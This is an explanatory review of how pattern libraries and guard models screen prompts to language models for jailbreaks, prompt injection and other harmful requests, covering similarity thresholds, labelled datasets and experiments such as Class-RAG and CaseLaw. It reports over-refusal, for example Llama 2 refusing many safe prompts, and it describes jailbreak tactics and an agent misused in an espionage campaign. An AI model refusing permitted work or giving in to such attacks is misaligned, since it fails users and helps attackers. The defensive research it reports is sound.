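# Pattern libraries for detecting harmful prompts to language models: how they are built, refined and moved to new threats

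## How a pattern library screens a request

A pattern library is a searchable collection of labelled prompts, or of written descriptions of attacks, that a developer uses to judge new requests to a language model. When a prompt arrives, a program searches the library for similar entries and uses them to decide whether to pass the prompt to the model. Developers use the library to catch harmful requests, which ask for help with something the system's policy forbids. Some of these are jailbreaks, prompts worded to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Developers also screen for prompt injection, where someone hides an instruction in material the model reads, such as a web page, to redirect what the model does.

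Developers already train their models to refuse harmful requests, but the training leaves gaps. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2026) reports that jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against an unguarded model and 4.4% of the time once the company's first classifiers, from 2025, screened its inputs and outputs. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a real espionage campaign in which attackers used Anthropic's coding agent to attempt intrusions into roughly thirty organizations. The paper proposes having the model assess each conversation just after it responds, whereas a prompt screen checks the request before the model has produced anything.

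Screening with Anthropic's first classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, explains that the difficult prompts are near the policy boundary, because the vocabulary of malware, fraud or self-harm appears in attacks but also in journalism, defensive security and victim support.

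The usual tool for this job is a guard model, a separate model that labels a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) puts current guard models at 1 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), although HaloGuard has 0.8 billion. Instead of training a guard model, a developer can write a system prompt that tells a general-purpose model to answer BLOCK or ALLOW, as in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026).

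HaloGuard was trained on 1,259,451 labelled prompts, but unlike a pattern library, the finished guard model doesn't look up examples when it screens a request. Training turned the examples into weights, so it is hard to trace a verdict to a particular example. To cover a new attack, the developer has to retrain the model. With a library, the developer adds an entry instead. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Class-RAG* that a new entry takes effect in minutes to hours, while retraining takes days to weeks. An operator can also read the library entries that matched a request. The two tools work well together because a library can supply examples to a guard model.

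### Three kinds of entry

The simplest entry is a text rule: a keyword, or a regular expression, which is a compact notation for a family of strings. The expression "colou?r", for instance, matches both "color" and "colour". Rules cost almost nothing to run and a person can check them by eye, but a rule catches only the wordings its author foresaw. Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, compared five defences on small open models from 2024 and 2025, using 74 attack prompts per configuration. Filtering by keywords and patterns came out weakest. With it in place, about 42% of the attacks still worked on Llama 3.2 3B. (They used harder prompts here than in their tests without defences, so the figure does not reveal how many attacks the filter stopped.)

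A second kind of entry is a stored prompt with its label and its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together, so a reworded prompt can still lie close to similar stored prompts, and a translated one sometimes can too. In *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026) built a library of 13,811 unsafe English prompts, each with an embedding of 1,024 numbers, and tested it on prompts in Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Other libraries also store harmless prompts, so the program can compare a request with both kinds. In tests by Jaiswal and colleagues, a filter of this kind did better than the text rules, though roughly 25 to 30% of attacks still worked on the larger models.

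The remaining kind is a written description of an attack method, such as "the prompt hides its purpose behind a role-play". *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls these descriptions "attack essences". They leave out the prompt's original wording, so they should match other prompts that use the same method. Every request takes extra computation, because a model must describe the new prompt before the search can start.

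Working tools mix these kinds of pattern. *NOVA*, an open-source prompt-matching program by fr0gger, lets one rule contain a regular expression, a phrase with a similarity threshold and a plain-language check that a model carries out. The plain-language check resembles a written description, but it is an instruction to the checking model rather than a record of a known attack.

### One screening, step by step

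Take a library of stored prompts. The program first turns the new prompt into an embedding, using the same embedding model that produced the entries' embeddings; numbers from two different models would not be comparable. Next comes retrieval, which means finding the library entries closest to the new prompt. The common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings drawn as arrows from the same point:

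cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of the arrow a, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The value depends only on the arrows' directions. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose each text's embedding has only two numbers. A harmful entry has (5, 12), a harmless entry has (2, 0), and the new prompt has (4, 3). These vectors have lengths 13, 2 and 5.

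- New prompt and harmful entry: (4×5 + 3×12) / (5×13) = 56/65 ≈ 0.86
- New prompt and harmless entry: (4×2 + 3×0) / (5×2) = 8/10 = 0.80

The last step is the verdict, and there are two common ways to reach it. One is to use a threshold, where the program finds the highest similarity between the prompt and any harmful entry, then blocks the prompt if that number reaches a cutoff. The invented prompt would be blocked at a cutoff of 0.80 but allowed at 0.90.

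The other way is to give the prompt and its nearest entries to a language model, which uses the entries as worked examples to decide whether the prompt is harmful. In the invented case, the model would receive one harmful and one harmless entry at similar distances, and it would have to read the prompt itself to tell which one it resembles more. Some systems use both methods. In Xiang and colleagues' design, a threshold determines whether the program fetches the five closest entries, and a model then judges the prompt using those entries.

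Small changes in the threshold have large effects. On one English test set, with an embedding model from 2024, Alanova and colleagues caught 27.2% of unsafe prompts at a threshold of 0.790 and wrongly flagged 1.3% of safe ones. At 0.725, they caught 78.0% and wrongly flagged 28.4%. Few services could tolerate that many false alarms, but the higher threshold misses nearly three in four unsafe prompts.

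Adding entries without changing the threshold has a similar effect to lowering it: the library flags more prompts, both harmful and safe. Under the nearest-entry rule, a new harmful entry can raise a prompt's highest similarity but never lower it. When Alanova and colleagues went from a quarter of their entries to the full set, the share of unsafe English prompts they caught rose from 94.8% to 98.1%, and the share of safe prompts they flagged rose from 63.2% to 80.1%.

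False alarms matter less when a model reviews what the first check flags, because they then use some extra computing time instead of causing a refusal. Anthropic made this argument for its second-generation system, which uses a probe instead of a pattern library as its first stage. The probe takes little compute, reads the model's internal activity and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

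A high cosine similarity does not always mean that two texts have the same meaning. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited software that uses cosine similarity to check whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. An instruction to withhold a study drug from certain patients scored 0.9608 against its opposite, an instruction to administer the drug. The deployed check that Frias examined caught none of 56 changes that broke the meaning. These were quality checks for AI agents and the test sets were small, so the failure rate does not apply to harmful-prompt filters. The filters probably share the weakness, though, because a hard benign example (a harmless prompt that looks like a harmful one) may differ from a library entry by only a few words. In the audit, some embedding models were much better than others at separating similarly worded texts with different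 meanings, but even for the good ones no single cutoff suited both close and distant wordings.

Large libraries also accumulate near-copies of the same attack. Clustering groups entries whose embeddings lie close together, so the developer can keep a few representatives and drop the rest. In k-means, a standard method, the developer picks the number of groups, k. The algorithm places k centres, assigns each entry to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The entry nearest each centre then represents its group. The smaller library is quicker to search, but it can lose rare attacks. An unusual prompt may end up in a large group represented by a differently worded prompt, or alone in a group that the developer discards as noise, as Chen and colleagues did with clusters of fewer than two examples in one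 of their libraries.

### How researchers score a screen

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful attempts that get past the defence. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless prompts that the defence flags. The two rates should be read together because a filter that blocks everything has an ASR of 0% but an FPR of 100%.

It also pays to check what an ASR divides by. Alanova and colleagues sent 500 unsafe prompts, machine-translated into Russian, to Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025. Without the filter 214 of them succeeded, an ASR of 42.8%. With the filter 5 succeeded, and the reported ASR went *up*, to 62.5%, because the calculation counts only the prompts that passed the filter, evidently eight of them. Divided by all 500, the figure is 1%. (They point out the problem themselves and recommend the absolute counts.)

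A filter that lets through 8 of 500 prompts has blocked 98% of them, but the strict threshold in the same paper caught 24.3% of the unsafe Russian prompts on this benchmark. The large reduction in attacks therefore almost certainly came from a much looser threshold, which would also have flagged many more harmless prompts.

ASR and FPR both depend on the threshold, but the area under the curve (AUC) does not. The AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Its weakness is that it averages over every possible threshold, including ones that no service would use. On the English test set described above, Alanova and colleagues measured a fairly high AUC of 0.829, but the filter found only about a quarter of the unsafe prompts when they held the FPR near 1%.

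AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. Chen and colleagues chose this score because it focuses on the harmful class, which suits data where the two classes are unequal in size. But the score also depends on how common harmful prompts are in the test set. For example, a detector that catches 90% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would raise 450 correct flags and 5 false ones in a test set of 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, a precision of 99%. In traffic of 100,000 prompts with 100 harmful ones, the same detector would raise 90 correct flags and 999 false ones, a precision of 8%. AUPRC scores from test sets with different proportions of harmful prompts are therefore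 not comparable.

### Four meanings of "domain"

Researchers often ask whether a detector works in a new "domain", and they use the word for at least four different changes.

A pattern library's threat domain is the kind of danger it was built to detect. If a library built from requests about chemical weapons is used to screen requests about fraud, it may have no entry close to the harmful ones, however plainly users word them.

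When the attack technique changes, the forbidden request stays the same but its disguise is different. Xiang and colleagues created this situation by applying eight jailbreak methods to one set of starting prompts. Stored prompts are at a disadvantage in such a test because the new wording resembles them less. Descriptions of attack methods should be less affected if the new disguise relies on a familiar trick.

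A pattern library's score can vary with the test dataset, because each collection of prompts has its own phrasing and labelling policy. The English library of Alanova and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.993 on one collection of prompt injections but 0.615 on Aegis 2.0, a broader safety dataset from NVIDIA. Some of a gap like this can come from the labels, since two teams of annotators may disagree about whether the same borderline prompt is harmful.

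Chen and colleagues worked with prompts for image generators, where the harm is in the picture. In a chat service, the harm is in the text of the answer, and with an agent, a model that can use tools, it may be in an action. The text alone may not show whether an instruction to an agent is an attack. An instruction to forward a file is ordinary when it comes from the user and an attack when it comes from a web page the agent is reading, but its embedding is the same in both cases.

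Most published tests change several features of the dataset at once. Aegis 2.0 differs from the prompt-injection collection in its range of topics, how templated its prompts are, and who assembled and labelled it, so the fall from 0.993 to 0.615 cannot be attributed to any one of these differences.

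## Where the labelled harmful and harmless prompts come from

Most published libraries start from prompts that researchers had already collected to test or train models, so the topics, phrasing and labelling mistakes of those collections carry over into the library.

### Harmful requests, plain and disguised

The simplest collections are lists of blunt harmful requests, the best known being AdvBench (2023) and HarmBench (2024). *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 520 requests in AdvBench and 400 text-only requests in HarmBench.

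Neither list looks much like real misuse, according to *Intent Laundering* (2026). The paper found more near-duplicates in them than in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It also found many requests with openly stated bad intent, which real attackers avoid. Clustering can remove the duplicates, but the wording is harder to fix. A library built from blunt requests may miss a harmful request that is calmly worded, and it may flag a harmless prompt that contains the same alarming words.

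Other collections contain jailbreaks that people wrote and shared on forums and similar sites. The best-known set is named DAN, after the "Do Anything Now" jailbreak. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) identified about 5,700 distinct jailbreak tactics in logs of ordinary chatbot conversations. It found only 510 in a DAN set, but it examined about 25 times as many prompts from the logs.

The same project then used GPT-4 to write plain harmful requests, and language models to disguise them with tactics from the logs. The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, has 50,050 plain harmful prompts and 82,728 disguised ones for training. Machine-made variants are easy to produce, but their labels are correct only if the requests are still harmful after a model has rewritten them. The project therefore used two filters to discard rewrites that had drifted off topic or no longer posed much risk.

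### JailbreakDB

Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), merged many of these collections into one dataset called JailbreakDB. It has 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources and 1,094,122 benign prompts from 14. Each row gives the system prompt, the user's prompt, a label (1 for jailbreak, 0 for benign), the source, and a "tactic" mark.

JailbreakDB has a tactic mark because it uses "jailbreak" more broadly than most people do, for any harmful request, including AdvBench's blunt ones. Within the jailbreak rows, a tactic value of 1 means the prompt uses an evasion tactic such as role-play or encoding, and 0 means it is a raw request. A developer who wants descriptions of attack methods needs the rows marked 1, since a raw request has no method to describe. The mark doesn't help find harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, because it only separates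 the jailbreak rows.

The collection is less varied than its size suggests. Four sources supply 81% of the jailbreak prompts, and the three largest (WildJailbreak, ReNeLLM and FuzzLLM) are all machine-made. A random sample of 1,000 jailbreak rows would contain about 302 from WildJailbreak, 282 from ReNeLLM, three from DAN and one from AdvBench. For testing defences, Hong and colleagues recommend sampling as evenly as possible across sources and reporting an average that weights every source equally. Sampling evenly would probably suit a pattern library too, though nine of the 48 sources have fewer than 100 prompts each.

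Merged datasets can also put test prompts into the library. JailbreakDB has 134,778 prompts from WildJailbreak, which equals WildJailbreak's 132,778 harmful training prompts plus its 2,000 test prompts. A library built from JailbreakDB could therefore contain the WildJailbreak test set, and a high score on that test might only show that the library can find exact copies.

The DAN prompts are much longer than the AdvBench prompts, averaging 2,681 characters compared with 73. Most of the text in a DAN prompt disguises the request, so the prompt's embedding probably reflects the disguise more than the request.

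One source supplies 45% of the benign prompts. Several of the benign sources are general instruction sets, which developers use to train chat models to follow requests. These sets represent everyday use reasonably well, but their prompts read very differently from the output of an attack generator. A classifier trained on both can learn to identify which dataset a prompt came from instead of whether it is harmful.

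### Labels by vote: the malicious-code prompt bank

Young and Moody (2026), in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, used votes by models to label prompts. They reduced four public collections from a total of 17,175 prompts to 3,133, mainly by dropping reworded variants and, in the largest collection, CySecBench, keeping only prompts phrased as commands to produce code. Five models from five companies then labelled each prompt CODE if it asked for working software or KNOWLEDGE if it asked for information in words. Each prompt received the label chosen by at least three models.

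The vote sorted the 3,133 requests into 1,618 code requests and 1,515 knowledge requests. A final quality check removed 64 of the code requests, leaving the 1,554 in the published bank. Nearly all of the drop therefore comes from setting aside knowledge requests, and very little from disagreement between the models.

The models voted between two labels, neither of which was "harmless". CySecBench consists largely of security questions, some as innocent as a request to list the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of weaknesses in web applications. The filter for commands should have removed most of these, but any harmless prompt that got through would still have received one of the two labels. A developer who imports the bank as harmful entries is therefore relying on the original collections to have judged correctly that the prompts are harmful.

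A library should distinguish requests for code from requests for knowledge because they share much of their vocabulary. A request to write a keylogger, which secretly records what someone types, probably lies close to a request to explain how keyloggers work. If a library stores both as harmful, it will tend to block students and security staff who want the explanation. A developer whose policy allows explanations should store requests for them as harmless.

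Mixing code and knowledge requests also makes test scores hard to interpret. A library that catches 90% of code requests and 30% of knowledge requests would score 90% on RMCBench, where the vote labelled all 473 prompts CODE, but 45% on AdvBench, where only 130 of the 520 got that label. Young and Moody make the same point about refusal rates. They also suspect that models refuse the two kinds of request through different mechanisms, a question they left to a separate study.

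To measure how well the models agreed, they used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of pairs of judges that gave a prompt the same label, averaged over the prompts. Pₑ is the share that would match if the judges had labelled at random in the same overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The bank's kappa was 0.876 on the 2,488 prompts for which all five models returned a valid label.

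In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) built a larger version with 6,675 prompts from eight collections, and it scored lower. Pairs of judges agreed 90.4% of the time. About 71% of the votes were for CODE, so chance agreement was 0.71² + 0.29² ≈ 0.588, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was (0.904 − 0.588) / (1 − 0.588) ≈ 0.77. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when almost every prompt has the same label. In RedCode, one of the eight collections, the majority chose CODE for all 160 prompts and pairs of judges agreed 85% of the time, but kappa was −0.08 because random labelling with the same share of CODE votes would have produced 86% agreement.

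Young and Moody used a second panel of models to label the larger version, and it gave the same label as the first panel to 94.45% of the 3,133 shared prompts. Of the 174 differences, 98 were prompts that the later paper counts as undecided in the first round, although the first paper reports no undecided prompts. Young and Moody take the match as evidence that the distinction is real and does not depend on the judges. Qwen3-Coder-Next is on both panels, although they describe the panels as having no judge in common, and GLM-5.1 in the second panel is a newer version of GLM-5 in the first. The match still gives their claim some support, since three of the five judges were entirely new. But no human labelled any of these prompts, so the figures measure only how often models agree with one another.

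### When labellers disagree

*Paved with True Intents* (2026) had human annotators relabel prompts from WildGuardMix, a public dataset for training guard models, and they agreed with the existing label on 72.5% of prompts. They changed 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. These three figures appear to be shares of all the prompts, since they add up to 100%. Changes from safe to harmful were more common among adversarial prompts (18.7%) than among plain ones (7.0%). This fits the idea that disguising a prompt can mislead whoever or whatever assigns the first label, although the annotators could also be wrong.

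*Protect* (2025), which describes a screening system for businesses, reports that a stronger "teacher" model changed about 21% of the original labels in its data, mostly by clearing items that had been wrongly marked as failing. Many collections give no agreement figure for their labels. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of thirteen malicious-code collections, notes that MOCHA, which has 10,084 training prompts, gives none.

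Some of the disagreement comes from borderline prompts. Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba, has a third label for these, "controversial". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) reports that doubling the proportion of safe examples in training made a model more permissive. The developers varied this proportion to find borderline prompts. A library could store the same label so that each service could decide how to treat those entries.

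Wrong labels probably do more damage in a library than in a guard model's training data. A guard model learns from many examples, so a few wrong labels may have little effect. In a library, a single mislabelled entry can decide the verdict on every prompt for which it is the closest match, until an operator corrects it.

### What hard benign examples are for

Ordinary harmless prompts represent everyday use, but few of them are close to violating the policy. Developers also need hard benign examples, which are harmless but close to the policy boundary, to test whether a filter responds to the request or just to the words in it.

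*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten harmless prompts that look harmful, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word with a second, harmless meaning, some describe violence in a video game, and some ask about crimes in history. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, made by changing as few words as possible, so that "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". These help identify models that simply answer everything. The original Mistral 7B, for example, refused hardly any of the safe prompts, but it also complied with more of the unsafe ones than any other model tested.

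Llama 2, another model from 2023, had the opposite problem. With its original system prompt, it fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It did worst on prompts that use dangerous-sounding words in a safe context, such as building a weapon in Minecraft, and fully refused 24 of those 25 prompts. Röttger and colleagues attribute this to over-sensitivity to particular words. Storing both a safe prompt and its unsafe counterpart in a library should help, although the developer can't then use the same prompts as a test.

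XSTest's prompts are single, undisguised English sentences. WildJailbreak has 78,706 harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, with role-play, invented rules and long preambles around an innocent question. It also has 50,050 plain harmless prompts modelled on XSTest's categories.

*WildTeaming at Scale* tested the effect of the harmless prompts by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on different parts of the dataset. A model trained on only the harmful prompts refused 54.4% of harmless jailbreak-style prompts, apparently because it had learned to refuse prompts that looked like jailbreaks. A model trained on all four types of prompt refused only 1.6%. It was slightly more vulnerable to harmful jailbreaks, which succeeded 1.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the harmful-only model.

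The benefit was narrow, however, as the two models refused similar shares of XSTest's safe prompts (10.0% and 8.8%). The jailbreak-style test had only 250 harmless prompts, made by the same method as the training data, so its results are weaker evidence of how the models would treat real users' prompts. The experiment also changed a model's training, not a library, but the same problem should arise in a library whose role-play entries are all harmful, because the entries closest to a harmless role-play prompt would all be harmful.

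### Why most flagged prompts are harmless

Harmful prompts make up 29% of JailbreakDB, but they are far rarer in most real traffic. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is harmful (a tenth of the share in the earlier precision example) and a filter detects 90% of harmful prompts with an FPR of 2%. In a million prompts, the filter would flag 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 19,998 of the 999,900 harmless ones.

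| Prompts screened | FPR | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmless share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million, 1 in 10,000 harmful | 2% | 90 | 19,998 | 99.6% |
| 1 million, 1 in 10,000 harmful | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 91.7% |
| All of JailbreakDB | 2% | 401,177 | 21,882 | 5.2% |

At the 2% false positive rate, only one flagged prompt in 223 is harmful. Cutting the rate to 0.1% raises that to about one in 12. A second model could review those flags with little compute, but blocking every flagged prompt would still mostly affect innocent users. The same filter looks much better on JailbreakDB, where 95% of its flags would be correct.

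Catching more of the harmful prompts barely raises the share of flags that are correct. Catching all 100 instead of 90 adds ten correct flags, while halving the 2% FPR removes about 10,000 false ones. For half of the flags to be correct, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.009%.

False positive rates that low are hard to measure on small test sets. One false alarm among XSTest's 250 safe prompts is a rate of 0.4%, and with no false alarms the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. JailbreakDB has enough benign prompts to measure such rates, since a rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,094 false alarms.

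The type of harmless prompt matters as well as the number. Suppose that hard benign prompts make up 1% of a service's traffic, and that the filter flags 30% of them and 0.1% of everything else. The overall false positive rate would be about 0.4%, and three quarters of the false alarms would come from the hard benign prompts.

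## Experiments with libraries of stored prompts

Class-RAG, which Chen and colleagues built at Meta in 2024, is an early library of stored prompts that was tested in unusual detail. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means giving a language model retrieved text along with its task. Class-RAG screens prompts for image generators, so most of its examples read like picture captions, and its results provide little direct evidence about jailbreaks of chat models. Its models are now old, but studies from 2026 still use it as a baseline.

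### How Class-RAG works

Each entry in the library has a prompt, a label, an embedding and a written explanation of the label. Chen and colleagues started with 61,128 training prompts from CoPro, a public dataset that sorts prompts by concept and matches unsafe prompts with safe rewrites. For each concept, they used k-means to divide the safe prompts into seven clusters and kept the example at the centre of each. They did the same with the unsafe prompts. This left 3,484 safe and 3,566 unsafe entries, about one for every nine training prompts.

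Llama 3 70B, a large open model from 2024, wrote the explanations. It received each prompt with its label and had to justify the label in at most 50 words, so it would also defend a wrong label. One training example in the paper contains four similar captions about a surgeon at work. Two are labeled "unsafe", one of them on the grounds that a description of surgery might glorify self-harm. The other two are labeled "safe" on the grounds that they describe medicine in a professional way. In another printed example, one entry has an error message instead of an explanation. An operator trying to understand a verdict would not learn much from these entries.

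A text-search model called DRAGON RoBERTa turns each new prompt into an embedding. The program finds the two nearest safe entries and the two nearest unsafe ones, using straight-line distance instead of cosine similarity. It gives all four, with their labels and explanations, to a classifier that Chen and colleagues made by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B. The classifier answers "safe" or "unsafe", and its score is the probability it gives to the word "unsafe".

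During training, the classifier also learned to cite the examples it relied on and give a short reason. It had to give its verdict first, so in use it can stop after one word to save time. The operator then gets the four retrieved entries but no explanation of how the classifier used them.

Because the program fetches two entries of each kind, even an innocent prompt reaches the classifier with two unsafe examples. The program doesn't pass on the distances, so the classifier has to determine from the text whether those examples are relevant.

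### What the library changes

A classifier of this kind can draw on both the retrieved entries and what it learned in training. To separate their effects, Chen and colleagues removed the explanations from the library and swapped every label, marking safe entries as unsafe and unsafe entries as safe. A classifier would reverse nearly all its verdicts if it relied entirely on the library, and none if it ignored the library.

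Before the swap, the classifier had judged all but three of 17,260 test prompts correctly. Afterwards it changed its verdict on 99.49% of the safe prompts, for which the library entries now indicated harm, but on only 12.29% of the unsafe ones, for which they indicated safety. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training and memorised unsafe content. The classifier behaves roughly as if it flags a prompt when either the entries or its own weights indicate harm.

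An operator who adds an unsafe entry for a new attack can therefore expect the classifier to follow it. Correcting a false alarm is harder. If a mislabelled entry caused the alarm, fixing the label may be enough, but if the alarm comes from the classifier's weights, adding a safe entry often won't remove it. This weakness matters because most flags in real traffic are false alarms.

The 12.29% doesn't measure how often individual corrections succeed, since an operator would change a few entries and leave the rest alone. Chen and colleagues didn't test the library with correct labels and no explanations, so some of the resistance might come from the missing explanations. They list better use of safe examples as future work.

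They also varied the number of retrieved examples, always with equal numbers of safe and unsafe ones. For this they used two outside collections of image prompts, I2P++ and UD, and a library that included entries from both. The scores below are AUPRC, averaged over the original prompts and eight distorted versions.

| Retrieved examples | I2P++ | UD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.303 | 0.932 |
| 2 | 0.632 | 0.965 |
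| 4 | 0.677 | 0.974 |
| 6 | 0.715 | 0.978 |
| 8 | 0.721 | 0.980 |

The first two examples account for nearly four fifths of the total gain on I2P++ and just over two thirds on UD. Some of that early gain may occur only because the classifier always had four examples in training, which makes a prompt with none unfamiliar. Beyond six examples the scores hardly change, but each added example makes every request longer and takes more compute to process.

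The examples also have to be relevant. With four examples from the CoPro library alone, the classifier scored 0.235 on I2P++, worse than with no examples.

### Damaged text and the choice of embedding

On undistorted CoPro prompts, Class-RAG scored an AUPRC of 1.000, but so did a version of Llama 3 8B that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned without a library. The test was too easy to show any benefit from retrieval. A perfect score is also suspicious when some labels are as debatable as those on the surgeon captions. Both models may have learned to recognise the style of CoPro's safe rewrites as well as the harm in the unsafe prompts.

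Chen and colleagues used a program to distort the prompts in eight ways, including typos and split words, which made them harder to classify. Class-RAG averaged 0.938 over the original and distorted prompts, compared with 0.908 for the model without a library. On a second CoPro test set, labelled out-of-distribution, its lead was much smaller (0.920 against 0.915), and it did worse than the plain model on split and merged words. The program distorted the text without taking the filter into account, so an attacker who could see which changes worked might evade the filter more often.

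Damaged text can make the search retrieve irrelevant entries before the classifier runs. In one example, stray spaces broke up the words of a caption about a clock tower, and the program retrieved two entries about old men, one about a dancer at a festival and one about a giggling child.

A better embedding model reduces this problem. Chen and colleagues also tried replacing DRAGON with WPIE, a small model that Meta had trained on content moderation data. The averages fell to 0.912 on the first test set and 0.901 on the second, where retrieval with WPIE was worse than no retrieval. Two embedding models are too few to show that search models like DRAGON are generally better for this than moderation models like WPIE, but the choice of embedding model affected the results about as much as having a library did.

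### Later tests of Class-RAG

Two papers from 2026 each include Class-RAG among the baselines for a new system. The researchers had less reason to tune Class-RAG than their own designs, so comparing Class-RAG with ordinary fine-tuning is more useful than comparing it with the new systems.

In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) made the CoPro task harder by asking models to classify each prompt as safe, sexual, hateful, violent or shocking. On 5,000 prompts, Class-RAG, which uses retrieval, averaged 84.8% for both precision and recall, slightly more than the 82.0% a fine-tuned model without retrieval averaged for both.

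It did not help in the tests by Wu, Lu and Mou (2026), in *CARO*, which used Chinese social media posts and other moderation data. They scored each system by F1, which combines precision P and recall R into one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. Class-RAG averaged an F1 of 75.5, while the same 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary fine-tuning reached 84.2. Class-RAG did worst on harmless posts, with an F1 of 56.0.

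Wu and colleagues suggest that a fixed library often has no good match for a new text, so the search returns entries that share its topic but not the point at issue. For example, when a harmless post asked whether the accent of ethnic Koreans in China is closer to that of North Korea, the retrieved examples included insults about South Korean students. Such matches could push a classifier towards a false alarm, particularly one that follows unsafe examples as readily as Class-RAG does.

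False alarms were also the main drawback of retrieval in *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats* (2025). With retrieved examples, GPT-3.5 found 96.9% of toxic messages, but its precision was 49.2%, so about half of its flags were wrong. These studies used chat messages and social media posts rather than prompts to a model, and people who write posts are usually not trying to get an answer. But the model still had to decide whether a retrieved example was relevant, as it would when checking prompts.

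### Letting the entries vote

Lu and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, built CaseLaw, a system in which no model judges the text after the search. The program finds the 16 entries nearest to the new text. Each entry has its own similarity threshold and counts as one vote for its label if the text meets that threshold. The label with the most votes wins. If the text meets none of the thresholds, it goes to a human reviewer.

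The individual thresholds let an operator limit the influence of a subtle entry. A stored post that only implies an insult might resemble many harmless posts, so Lu and colleagues give it a high threshold, and it votes only on close matches. They set each threshold using a separate set of labelled posts, weighing the violations the entry would help catch against the safe posts it would wrongly flag.

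CaseLaw averaged about 90% precision and recall on the five-category CoPro test, about five points above Class-RAG. Voting explains only part of this lead, because CaseLaw also prepares the text differently. Before the system computes an embedding, a model called NoteCap picks out suspicious passages and adds the main claim, the topic and the type of expression. In a simpler safe-or-unsafe test on CoPro, the system found 87.9% of unsafe prompts with this preparation, but only 65.8% when it voted using embeddings of the original text.

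The paper also tests what a voting library should contain, using 40,000 posts from Xiaohongshu's platform, RedNote. The posts concern hostility between men and women and have four risk levels, from safe to high. The average F1 rose from 64.0 with 1,000 entries to 72.3 with 5,000 and 83.8 with all 40,000.

Near-duplicates cancelled much of that gain. When three quarters of the 40,000 entries belonged to groups of near-duplicates, F1 fell to 69.5, lower than with 5,000 entries in the test of library size. Near-duplicates take several of the 16 places in the vote without adding new information, and if their shared label is wrong, the error is counted several times. This supports Chen and colleagues' decision to cluster their prompts and keep one from each group, although CaseLaw's results come from posts rather than prompts.

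Lu and colleagues then added exemptions to the policy, for example for posts that described one person's experience without generalising. This lowered the risk level of 10,000 of the dataset's 50,000 posts. After they updated the labels in CaseLaw's library, its average precision fell from 84.6% to 82.9%, while Class-RAG's fell from 79.5% to 66.0%. This fits the label-swapping experiment, because the exemptions move posts towards "safe", and Class-RAG is less likely to follow its library's labels in that direction. But Lu and colleagues describe Class-RAG's library as editable without saying whether they relabelled it, so the drop might only reflect outdated labels.

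### Training a small classifier on the embeddings

A developer can also use labelled prompts to train a small classifier that takes an embedding and returns a score. As with a guard model, the program doesn't search the prompts after training. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example.

Their embedding model has about 33 million parameters and represents each prompt with 384 numbers. They tried seven classifiers, the simplest being logistic regression. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant to get z, and converts z into a probability of harm:

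p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The program blocks a prompt if p is at least 0.25. Two other classifiers, HistGradientBoosting and LightGBM, combine hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

Another of the seven, k-nearest neighbours, works as a pattern library. It stores the training prompts and finds the five closest to each new prompt. Its score is the fraction of those five that are harmful, so at a threshold of 0.25 it flags a prompt when at least two are harmful. The paper therefore compares a library with trained classifiers on the same embeddings.

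| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | AUC | Average time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HistGradientBoosting | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.9% | 0.990 | 69.8 ms |
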